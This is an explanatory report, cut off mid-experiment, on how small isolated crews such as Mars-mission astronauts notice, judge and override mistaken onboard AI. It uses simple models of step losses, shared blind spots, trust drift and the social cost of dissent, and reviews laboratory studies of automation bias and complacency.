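# How small isolated crews supervise and override AI when they cannot appeal to anyone outside

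## What supervising an AI requires of an isolated crew

An isolated crew is a small group that lives and works together for weeks or months and cannot easily leave or take on new people. Examples include astronauts, the winter staff of polar stations, and submarine crews. When AI systems do part of the monitoring and diagnosis, the crew has to oversee them, which means watching what they do, judging whether they are right, and being able to change the outcome. In most workplaces, a person who doubts an AI can ask someone else, such as a specialist or the manufacturer, but an isolated crew often cannot reach anyone outside in time. Its members then have to settle the question among themselves. They may be tired, they answer to a commander, and they will have to keep living with one another for months.

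Four astronauts on the way to Mars might get a warning at three in the morning that carbon dioxide is building up in the cabin. The onboard AI attributes the rise to a stuck valve in the scrubber, the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air. It recommends shutting the scrubber down and following a repair procedure it has just written, and estimates that the crew has 30 minutes before the air begins to impair them. The engineer suspects a faulty sensor, in which case shutting down the scrubber would cause the emergency. A question to Earth and the reply would take 40 minutes in transit alone.

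The scene is hypothetical, but NASA is working towards the equipment in it. In a request for information to industry, NASA (2026) described onboard software that would diagnose faults nobody had predicted, estimate how long the crew has before each one does harm, and draft a new procedure where no certified one exists. The agency is testing the technology on several machines, including a carbon dioxide scrubber. The software should also accept the crew's hunches as input, including remarks like "I smell smoke", and the crew still chooses how to respond.

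That makes it a tool that recommends, and people decide whether to carry out its advice. The offline medical assistant that NASA is testing for astronauts also recommends (Tarre, *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, 2026). A system that acts carries out its choice unless somebody stops it. A current example is the planner that has run aboard the Perseverance Mars rover since late 2023. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that it has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. Older and simpler software can act too. Wu and Vera's *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions* reports that in December 2013, fault-detection software on the International Space Station (ISS) apparently cut power to a cooling pump because the ammonia in the loop was getting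 too cold.

An override means rejecting, stopping or reversing an AI's action or recommendation. A crew can in effect decline a tool's advice by doing nothing, but when a system acts on its own, its action stands unless the crew intervenes. Crews therefore need a working way to hold such a system back. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) lists the ability to inhibit autonomy among the technology gaps for Mars missions.

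### The five steps of an override

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. A crew needs five steps to get from monitoring to intervention. Someone must notice a problem, judge that the AI is wrong about it, and say so. The crew must then agree and act in time. If any step fails, the AI's choice stands, so the chance of a successful override can be calculated from the chance of success at each step.

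*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names four requirements for an overseer: the means to intervene, the knowledge to recognise a risk, enough self-control (a tired or drunk overseer lacks it), and the motivation to do the job properly. A person who meets all four can override the AI alone. In a crew, the most junior member may have the knowledge and the commander the means, so the crew also needs the junior member to speak up and the commander to listen.

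Noticing an AI's mistake depends on looking at something other than the AI's own output. The engineer in the example has presumably read a second sensor, or remembers how the first one behaved last month. A crew's checking rate is the share of the AI's outputs that someone verifies against independent information like this. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself, lowers this rate. It can lead to an omission error, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Fatigue is likely to affect checking before other parts of supervision, because checking is extra work that a tired person can skip without any immediate consequence.

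Trust also affects what a crew notices. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes good reliance as calibrated, meaning that trust matches how reliable the automation is in the situation at hand. Trust drift is a gradual change in trust, in either direction, that does not follow a change in the system's reliability. A crew may stop checking the system after months of correct diagnoses of routine faults, shortly before an unfamiliar fault occurs. It may also lose trust in the system after one embarrassing false alarm, even though the system is as reliable as before.

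Deciding that the AI is wrong is harder than noticing that something is odd. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong machine recommendation although other information contradicts it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests how poorly people tell good advice from bad on difficult problems. On questions where the model had low confidence, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion still reached the correct answer in only 29% of cases. That last figure may be the more worrying one for the crew with the scrubber, because the carbon dioxide keeps rising until somebody finds the real fault.

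Rank mainly affects whether someone speaks up. A junior astronaut who disputes a diagnosis the commander has already accepted is contradicting both the AI and the commander, and nobody can transfer to another team. When the crew has to agree, the risk is groupthink, Irving Janis's name for poor decisions by a close group that values agreement above testing its assumptions. The engineer may speak up and find that three colleagues would rather the matter were closed. Trust drift can have the same effect if the whole crew has come to trust the system together. Fatigue matters again at the last step because tired people work slowly. Rank can help at that point, because a commander who ends the discussion at minute ten leaves 20 minutes for the repair.

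Four people offer fewer than four independent chances of catching an error if there is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several safeguards fail together. Everyone aboard woke to the same alarm, trained on the same software and is reading the same display.

### When the AI is right

A crew can also fail by overriding an AI that is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Gaube and colleagues grade oversight by how effective it is. At the lower grades, people take over when the AI fails or detect its errors. Only the most demanding grade, which they call synergy, also requires oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

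People often rely too little on AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. It correctly contradicted a person's first answer in 21% of all cases, and people switched in only 34% of those. It wrongly contradicted them in 13% of cases, and they kept their answer in 80% of those. Out of 100 cases, then, people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about 14 times and gave up a right answer about three times. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same imbalance among teams answering questions with AI advisers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. But when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of misled teams rose above 10%.

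These results seem to conflict with the 61% who followed wrong suggestions on hard questions. A plausible explanation is that people defend an answer they have already formed but accept a suggested one when they have none. If so, an engineer who has diagnosed the scrubber before reading the AI's recommendation will be less likely to accept a wrong one than a commander who reads the recommendation first.

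Wrongful overrides do more harm as the AI improves. Suppose a crew rejects 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If the AI is right 77% of the time, the crew's overrides do more good than harm as long as it rejects fewer than about 24 of every 100 correct recommendations. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the crew must reject fewer than one in 100. A crew whose judgment hasn't changed can therefore start doing more harm than good because the AI got better. AI systems are moving in this direction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that the builders of many AI systems aim to produce better decisions than human experts make.

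The assumption of equal harm seldom holds in practice. Replacing a healthy valve wastes a spare part, while shutting down a healthy scrubber could kill the crew, so the ability to override the AI can be worth keeping even if the crew seldom uses it well. Vera adds that humans and AI succeed and fail in different ways, which is another reason to keep it. An accurate system may still be wrong about something a person in the cabin can smell.

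### What outside appeal supplies

Outside appeal means putting a disputed decision to someone outside the crew who can answer before the decision takes effect. Astronauts near Earth can do this almost continuously through mission control, an example of what an isolated crew lacks.

Mission control provides, among other things, fresh attention. Vera counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, so someone rested is always looking at the data. During the Apollo 16 moonwalks, controllers watching a video feed spotted loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and had a crewmate secure them before they could snag. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) retell the episode in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* and treat it as a small matter in isolation, but such catches add up over a mission.

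Ground control's most obvious contribution is expertise. The ISS controllers cover 22 disciplines and have roughly 660 years of console experience between them. According to Wu and Vera, up to 150 people may work on a single major fault, and some of the engineering records they consult exist only on the ground. When Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters in succession on its approach to the station in June 2024, the pilot at one point could not fully control it. Controllers analysed the failures in real time and restored most of the thrusters. Wu cites the docking in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* as an example of how ground experts help a crew.

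Mission control also has authority over the commander. Its flight directors weigh risks and make decisions, so an engineer who cannot persuade the commander can take the argument to them. Lastly, people on the ground are not involved in the crew's personal relationships and quarrels. This last benefit is an inference from the arrangement, because Parisi and colleagues sort the ground's work into direct control, oversight and guidance, decision making and problem solving, and none of these headings covers it. A crew can also lose this benefit through detachment, a growing psychological distance from the people directing it from outside, which may leave a working radio link unused.

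Berger and colleagues also used their data to calculate what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people tend to get the same problems wrong as the AI does. On these figures, a second person whose only advantage is independence does more to prevent wrongful overrides than to stop a mistaken AI. However, the second person in this analysis had no additional data or engineering records, which are much of what mission control offers.

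### How delay removes it by degrees

Whether a crew can appeal depends as much on how urgent the decision is as on how far away the crew is. An answer that takes 40 minutes is useless for a toxic leak but adequate for a change of schedule. Parisi and colleagues allow 20 minutes for a message to reach Earth from Mars, 15 for the ground team to work on the problem and 20 for the reply, so the crew receives advice on a situation as it stood up to an hour earlier. Vera therefore expects Earth to keep managing everything that is not urgent. Earth cannot do even that when the Sun comes between the planets and blocks communication for nearly two weeks.

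NASA's researchers have worked out which duties would pass from the ground to the crew as the delay lengthens.

| Round-trip delay | What passes to the crew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Manual landing of Apollo 11 |
| 5–10 seconds | Complex tasks without live guidance | An ultrasound scan with the doctor on Earth |
| 1–5 minutes | Time-critical decisions | Restarting a critical system after an unexpected shutdown |
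| About 10 minutes | Continuous management of the vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

At the longest communication delays, people on Earth still handle analysis and strategy. Parisi and colleagues call these thresholds notional because no mission data exist for delays beyond three seconds. They set the thresholds partly by replaying old emergencies with a delay added.

Apollo 13 shows why a communication delay of even a few seconds could be harmful. Controllers believed a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, and the crew had to start up the lunar module and save its navigation data within that time, using procedures that normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the steps as they went along, while three astronauts read them back, asked questions and confirmed each one. Parisi and colleagues think the delays of 5 to 14 seconds they expect on new Moon missions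 might be enough to disrupt an exchange like that.

Parisi and colleagues replayed the 2013 space station pump shutdown as if it had happened on a Mars mission. In the original event, controllers on Earth began the restart and decided which equipment to switch off while the astronauts carried on with their normal day. The repair took about two weeks of round-the-clock work. In the Mars version, four astronauts face about 30 alarms by themselves. Two run the restart, one performing the steps and the other checking them, while the other two decide what to power down. Later someone has to test a valve by hand, and someone has to keep Earth informed. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the work would overwhelm a small crew. With one person checking the restart steps and the others occupied, nobody is free to ask whether the software was right to stop the pump.

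Such moments would be rare, but some would probably occur. By Vera's count, the ISS has averaged 1.7 vehicle incidents a year that required urgent diagnosis. At the same rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five.

### Where the evidence is missing

There are few direct tests of long communication delays, and most come from analog missions, which simulate some of the conditions of a space mission for a crew on Earth. In a 21-day analog mission with a 20-minute delay each way, *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) found that controllers completed all of their real-time tasks but only 16.7% of the delayed ones. The drop is large, but it comes from a single exploratory study that measured the people on the ground, not the crew.

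*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 papers and found one experiment at a lunar delay. None of the papers tested problem-solving at the longest Mars delay, 22 minutes each way. Karasinski (2025) counted 52 studies, of which 15 were relevant to spaceflight and examined the effects of delay. Artemis II has since flown with a real lunar delay (Tekip, 2026, *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure*).

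The gap is wider for AI, because almost nobody has observed the same isolated crew go through all five steps. Studies of automation measure how people notice and judge a machine's errors, but they typically test one person, or a few strangers, on a task for about an hour. The participants have no commander they must live with and no five-month history with the software. Studies of isolation measure how a confined group speaks up and agrees. They follow real crews for weeks or months, but few of those crews have had an AI to supervise.

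## Models of how a crew's oversight weakens

Simple mathematical models can combine what these two kinds of study measure separately. Four small models each isolate one way a crew's oversight can weaken: losses at successive steps, shared blind spots, trust drift, and the social cost of dissent. Their numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and were not measured in an isolated crew.

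### Losses at each step

The first model treats an override as five steps and multiplies their chances of success. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, someone notices a problem 90% of the time. That person concludes that the AI is wrong in 80% of those cases, says so 80% of the time after reaching that conclusion, and persuades the crew 80% of the times they speak up. Once persuaded, the crew acts soon enough 90% of the time. The chance of a successful override is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.41, so most of the AI's errors stand even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. To raise the overall chance to 90%, five equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 98% of the time.

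A slight weakening at every step can therefore do as much damage as a severe one at a single step. If fatigue cuts each of the five rates by a tenth, the overall chance drops to 0.24. The noticing rate alone would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.53 to have the same effect.

Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into three activities: monitoring, deciding and intervening. Someone with the authority to act alone needs only these three and, with the same success rate for each, succeeds 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). In this model, a commander who personally spots an error is much more likely to stop it than a junior member who has to persuade the others. The model doesn't account for the needless overrides that the junior member's two extra steps presumably prevent.

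Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate covers only cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Rates from separate experiments don't meet that condition, because the same tiredness or tension can affect several steps at once. For example, a crew might succeed at each of five steps 95% of the time when rested and 65% of the time when exhausted. If it spends half its time in each state, each step averages 80%, and multiplying the averages gives a 33% chance of completing all five. The crew's actual average is 44%, but its chance is 77% when rested and only 12% when exhausted.

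The model also allows for only one attempt to correct an error. An engineer whom the others ignore may raise the matter again, and a second, independent attempt would increase the overall chance of correcting the error from 41% to 66%. In urgent situations, there is no time for a second attempt. To test the model, researchers could plant AI errors in a simulated mission and record the step at which each attempt to correct one ends. If crews stopped far more errors than expected from the success rates measured separately for each step, a single chain of steps would be the wrong description.

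### Blind spots that the crew shares

Four people should miss far fewer errors than one, because only one of them has to notice a problem. If each person has a 0.3 chance of missing an error, and they miss errors independently, the chance that all four miss the same one is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008.

The same multiplication can overstate how much safety an AI adds, because it assumes that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory worker who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Together they miss 6% (20% × 30%), or 15% if the worker is so tired that he or she spots only half. Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is one in which errors become correlated, for example because people defer uncritically to the AI. A worker who looked only where the AI pointed would miss 30% of hazards,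 more than the 20% missed without the AI.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures in machines. Their beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures comes from a cause that disables all the units. Call that share *b*. Applied to a crew of four, the model puts the chance that everyone misses an error at

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)⁴.

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers four separate lapses that coincide by chance. With *b* = 0.2, the total is 0.060 + 0.003, or about 0.063, which is nearly eight times the figure for people who lapse independently.

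| People watching | All miss the error, if independent | All miss it, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

A fifth crew member would barely lower the figure, but an outsider who is just as fallible and shares none of the crew's blind spots would cut it from 0.063 to 0.019. Few real outsiders are that independent, though the calculation also leaves out any expertise they would bring.

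Hardware shows the same levelling-off as the table. Jones (2025) points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that redundancy cannot push the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Common causes typically account for about a tenth of hardware failures, and having more than two or three identical units usually adds little. If a tenth were also right for crews, four people would all miss an error with probability 0.035. The same problem affects machines like the scrubber. Jones (2015), in *Diverse Redundant Systems for Reliable Space Life Support*, describes an ideal case in which three life-support units, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing during a mission, all fail in only one mission in a thousand. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the beta-factor model gives about one in 90. Jones therefore recommends backups of different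 designs.

A crew can escape some shared causes of failure more easily than others. *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2012) distinguishes common event failures, in which one outside event disables several units, from common mode failures, in which units fail in the same way for the same reason, perhaps at different times. A spare part in storage survives the event but has the same design flaw. By analogy, a rested crew member can give a useful second opinion on a decision the others made while exhausted, but will make the same mistake as them if the whole crew learned the same wrong rule in training.

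How far the crew's misses level off depends on an assumption that few experiments could check. Analysts of human error at nuclear plants often use a method called THERP, which assumes that after one failure, the chance that the next action also fails is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is the next action's ordinary error rate and *a* is the degree of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the method's values for low, moderate and high dependence (5%, 14.3% and 50%) have no documented basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. A study of pairs could not distinguish THERP's moderate dependence from *b* = 0.2, because for two people *b* = 0.2 corresponds to an *a* of about 13%. The results differ more for four people. If each person's ordinary miss rate is 0.3 and each miss depends only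 on the previous person's, moderate dependence gives a 0.3 × 0.4³, or 0.019, chance that all four miss, compared with 0.063 for *b* = 0.2, because under THERP the chance keeps shrinking with every person added.

Yang and Park estimated *a* by counting how often student operators of a simulated nuclear plant failed at both of two actions. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, but each rested on only one or two joint failures, and the same person performed both actions. Crews could be tested with a similar count. If four people check for 100 planted errors, all four would miss about one error under independence and about six under the beta-factor model. A count near one would refute the assumption that their blindness is shared this strongly. If misses kept falling without slowing as crews grew, that would refute the model's prediction that they level off.

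### How trust drifts when nobody checks

Miss rates can also change over months as the crew's trust changes. If a crew discovers errors only by checking, and counts every unchecked output as correct, it perceives an error rate of *c* × *e*, where *c* is the fraction of outputs it checks and *e* is the AI's true error rate. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time then seems wrong only 1% of the time to a crew that checks a fifth of its outputs.

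That impression can lead the crew to check even less. Suppose that every check reveals the truth and that the crew checks everything in the first month, then sets each later month's checking rate at ten times the error rate it perceived the month before.

| Month | Checking rate | Perceived error rate | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
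| 3 | 25% | 1.3% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.6% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.3% | 4.7 |

By the fifth month the crew has almost stopped checking the system, although its reliability has not changed. Under the same rule, the crew would keep checking everything from an AI that was wrong more than 10% of the time, so oversight would disappear only for more reliable systems.

The decline depends mainly on how the crew estimates the AI's error rate. If it picks outputs to check at random and divides the errors it finds by the number it checked, it will estimate 5% however often it checks. The decline occurs only if the crew relies on a cruder impression, such as "it hasn't been wrong for weeks". Some errors also become obvious without a check, as when a repair fails. If this happened with one unchecked error in five, the checking rate would level off at about 17%.

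People who trust an AI too much lose time overall, even if they otherwise allocate their effort perfectly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search whose length depends on how often a person expects to find an error. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes. Someone who correctly believes that the AI is wrong 5% of the time should check each output for about nine minutes, and will miss an error in 0.85% of outputs. Someone who wrongly believes the rate is 1% will check for less than a minute and miss an error in 4.2% of outputs. The second person saves about eight minutes per output but later loses about 20.

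Lijo also calculates how much evidence would justify giving up checks altogether. At the same costs, a person would need 352 consecutive outputs, all checked and correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough. A crew might collect that many routine outputs, but at the space station's rate of 1.7 urgent diagnoses a year, collecting 352 of those would take about 200 years.

Lijo tested the prediction with AI reviewers checking drafts written by another AI. When he told a reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This supports the claim that beliefs about error rates affect checking effort, but only in one AI model with explicit costs, and it does not show that people behave this way. The reviewer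 also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the theoretical model predicted a gradual change.

People may stop checking an AI's work even when they judge the AI accurately. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the benefit of getting a task right against the effort of doing it or checking it. They know exactly how good the AI is, but many still stop checking because the effort isn't worth it to them. A tiny difference in a worker's ability can change the best choice from careful checking to none. A sudden drop in a crew's checking would fit this model better than the steady halving in the table.

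*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking might be a habit that has little to do with trust. A crew that reads a second sensor because the procedure requires it may keep doing so however much it trusts the AI, in which case the drift would never start. Checks can also miss errors, which makes the AI look even better. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found in all three waves of a study that participants' confidence in their checking did not match their competence.

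Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a crew every month how often it thinks the AI is wrong and comparing the answers with the true rate. If the estimates stayed near 5% while checking fell, effort would explain the decline better than drift. If checking held steady while trust rose, the model would be wrong about that crew.

### What dissent costs

A crew member who suspects an error still has to decide whether to oppose the AI. Let *p* be the probability they assign to the AI being wrong. Let *F* be the loss from a needless override, *M* the loss from following a wrong recommendation, and *s* the social penalty for opposing the others, which might be the commander's irritation or a month of tension at meals.

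Following the AI has an expected cost of *pM*. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* + *s*, because the person pays *s* whether or not the AI was wrong. Overriding is therefore the better choice for that person when

*p* > (*F* + *s*)/(*M* + *F*).

With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and no social penalty (*s* = 0), the threshold is 0.2. Raising *s* to 1 moves it to 0.4. An engineer who sees a 30% chance that the AI is wrong is then personally better off keeping quiet, even though overriding would be better for the crew. If *s* reaches 4, the threshold is 1, and the engineer has no personal reason to override even when certain that the AI is wrong.

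The social penalty for overriding the AI matters less when the stakes are high. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a needless override, a social penalty as large as the harm of a needless override raises the probability of error at which a crew member would override only from 1% to 2%. On this reasoning, people should defer to rank over a doubtful maintenance schedule sooner than over a failing scrubber. But an emergency may look like routine maintenance when it begins, and people may then stay silent about it.

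The threshold also depends on how the crew treats dissenters afterwards. If it forgives anyone who turns out to be right, the social cost *s* falls only on needless overrides and the threshold becomes (*F* + *s*)/(*M* + *F* + *s*). In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.33. It also means that no social cost, however large, can deter someone who is certain an override is needed.

The most doubtful assumption is that people estimate *p* before they think about the social cost. A junior member may take the commander's confidence as evidence that the AI is right. Rank would then lower *p* without changing the threshold. An experiment could tell participants how likely the AI is to be wrong, then let half object in private and half openly. If both groups began objecting at the same level of doubt, the social cost would be negligible. Existing experiments on rank and conformity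 are relevant, though few involve an AI.

Trust drift and reluctance to dissent can each suppress the same justified objection. Suppose the engineer sees a sensor reading that is ten times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If the engineer starts from the true error rate of 5%, the reading raises *p*, the estimated probability that the AI is wrong, to 0.34, which is enough to object when the threshold is 0.2. If the engineer starts from a perceived rate of 1%, *p* rises only to 0.09, which is too low. An engineer who starts from the true rate but has a threshold of 0.4 would also stay silent.

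### A simulation with social feedback

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how trust and social pressure affect each other over time. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated people choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. They usually pick the option with the highest expected payoff, given their own skill, the effort involved and their current trust in the AI. Verifying shows them how good the answer was. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them weaker evidence that tends to overstate its quality, although they don't fully assume it was correct.

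The agents also learn from their neighbours in a network. When they shared only their experiences of the AI, their levels of trust converged, but overreliance (how often they accepted wrong answers unchecked, weighted by severity) stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Biswas also tested a social influence that made unchecked acceptance more attractive to an agent the more of its neighbours had just done it. As this influence rose from zero to its highest setting, the share of choices in which agents verified fell from 29% to 0.2% and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the AI nor the agents' abilities had become worse.

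The social pull resembles *s* in the dissent model, since both make it easier to go along with the group. In a crew of four, each person makes up a third of any other member's colleagues. Under the simulation's choice rule, with the social pull at half its highest setting, one colleague who stops checking multiplies another member's odds of accepting an answer unchecked, relative to verifying it, by about 2.7. If all three colleagues stop, the odds rise twentyfold. Nobody has measured the strength of this pull in a real crew.

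Biswas also looked for hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new state after the original cause has gone. A crew might, for example, go on accepting unchecked answers after the social pressure had eased. The simulation showed no hysteresis. Agents who began with high trust ended up verifying as often as those who began with low trust, at every strength of the social pull. A simplified equation in the same paper does allow hysteresis when the pull is strong enough, and Biswas attributes its absence from the simulation to chance and to differences among the agents. Four people who trained together may differ less than 400 simulated agents, so hysteresis could still occur in a real crew.

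In the simulation, making checks visible raised verification more than making them easier. With a poor AI, hard tasks and a moderate social pull towards accepting the AI's output, agents verified 4% of the time. Cutting the effort of verification to a quarter raised that to 12%, while weakening the social pull by 40% raised it to 17%. All agents verified when they could see others doing so, but in that test visible checking had more than three times the pull of visible acceptance, so the comparison is uneven. When visible checking had a weaker pull, verification recovered only partly.

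Influential agents mattered when they shared their opinions of the AI and not just their experiences. Giving the best-connected agents low initial trust reduced overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272, while high initial trust changed behaviour little because trust was already high. A commander who openly doubts the AI might also reduce overreliance, though the simulated agents have no ranks and never need to agree on a decision.

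Biswas presents the results as the likely direction of effects, not as forecasts. In the simulation, the AI's quality never changes, the network is fixed, and verification is highly simplified. Biswas expects real overreliance to build gradually, making it harder to notice than a sudden collapse. Biswas also proposes experiments over many sessions that vary whether people can see their colleagues checking. If this did not affect how often people checked, the simulation's central mechanism would be wrong.

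## Experiments on one tired or inattentive supervisor

One person alone can do the first two steps of an override, which are noticing a problem and judging that the AI is wrong about it. Psychologists have measured both steps in laboratories since the early 1990s, mostly with students and with automated aids much simpler than current AI. Their experiments show how often a lone supervisor catches a machine's mistakes, and give reason to doubt that tired people always rely on the machine more.

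### An aid that failed 12 times in 100

In *Automation*, Skitka's study for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour. Keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error by looking at the rest of the screen.

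Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Commission errors were even more common, as students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The five-step model's example assumed that a crew would notice a problem and judge the AI wrong 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, a single student did so only 35% of the time.

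Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group, and on the 12 where it failed they gave about six fewer. This comparison counts every mistake equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. The difference in harm could easily be that large on a spacecraft, where the unfamiliar faults an AI is likely to get wrong may also be the dangerous ones.

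The benefit also depends on how often the aid fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting a similar threshold, with people possibly doing worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below 70–75%.

The students' answers afterwards suggest that they underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but they estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that such underestimates are common, possibly because people expect machines to be perfect and see each error as a serious failing. People may still use an aid they doubt because it saves mental effort for other tasks. If Skitka's students were doing that,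 it helped them little, because they tracked the target no better than the students without an aid and found the work just as hard.

Students' answers about responsibility predicted their errors better than their estimates of the aid's reliability did. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and markers followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). Those who thought the aid was wrong more often followed fewer wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's commentary describes this second relationship in the opposite direction, but the correlation in the table is negative. A correlation of −0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between students. Asking crew members how much they trust an AI might therefore help to identify the less careful ones, but it would not reveal how often they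 check.

People can also use an aid fairly sensibly even when their trust ratings don't reflect its reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups never differed in how much they said they trusted it.

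### Why steady reliability lowers detection

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Complacency is a different problem, in which people monitor an automated system too little, typically because other tasks compete for their attention.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The share it missed stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were detecting substantially fewer of the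 missed malfunctions than people with variable automation. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions, so the difference depended on having other tasks and cannot be explained by the tedium of watching.

A likely explanation is that checking the automated system takes attention away from steering. If the system always behaves the same way, each check reveals little new, and people shift their attention to tasks that visibly suffer when neglected. When reliability varies, a period of poor performance reminds them to keep checking. People probably don't need to think highly of the automation to stop checking it, because some of the systems with constant reliability performed poorly throughout.

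A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not remove it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that some people called up readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of the readings a crew member opened would therefore overstate how often that person properly checked the aid.

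On this evidence, a dependable AI is hard to supervise on a spacecraft, because the system may behave the same way for months and the crew has plenty of other work. Someone with no other task would watch it better, but in the replay of the pump shutdown on a Mars mission, all four astronauts were already busy. A second person who also has other work may not be enough, since pairs made as many errors as individuals in another of Skitka's experiments.

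### A night without sleep

An experiment in Berlin found that tired people kept up their checking, which seems like the first thing they would give up. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that regulated oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm sounded and an aid offered a diagnosis. For half the students, the aid could also carry out the repair once they approved it.

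Each student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of the second session, when it made its only mistake. Half the students faced that mistake in the day session and half in the night session.

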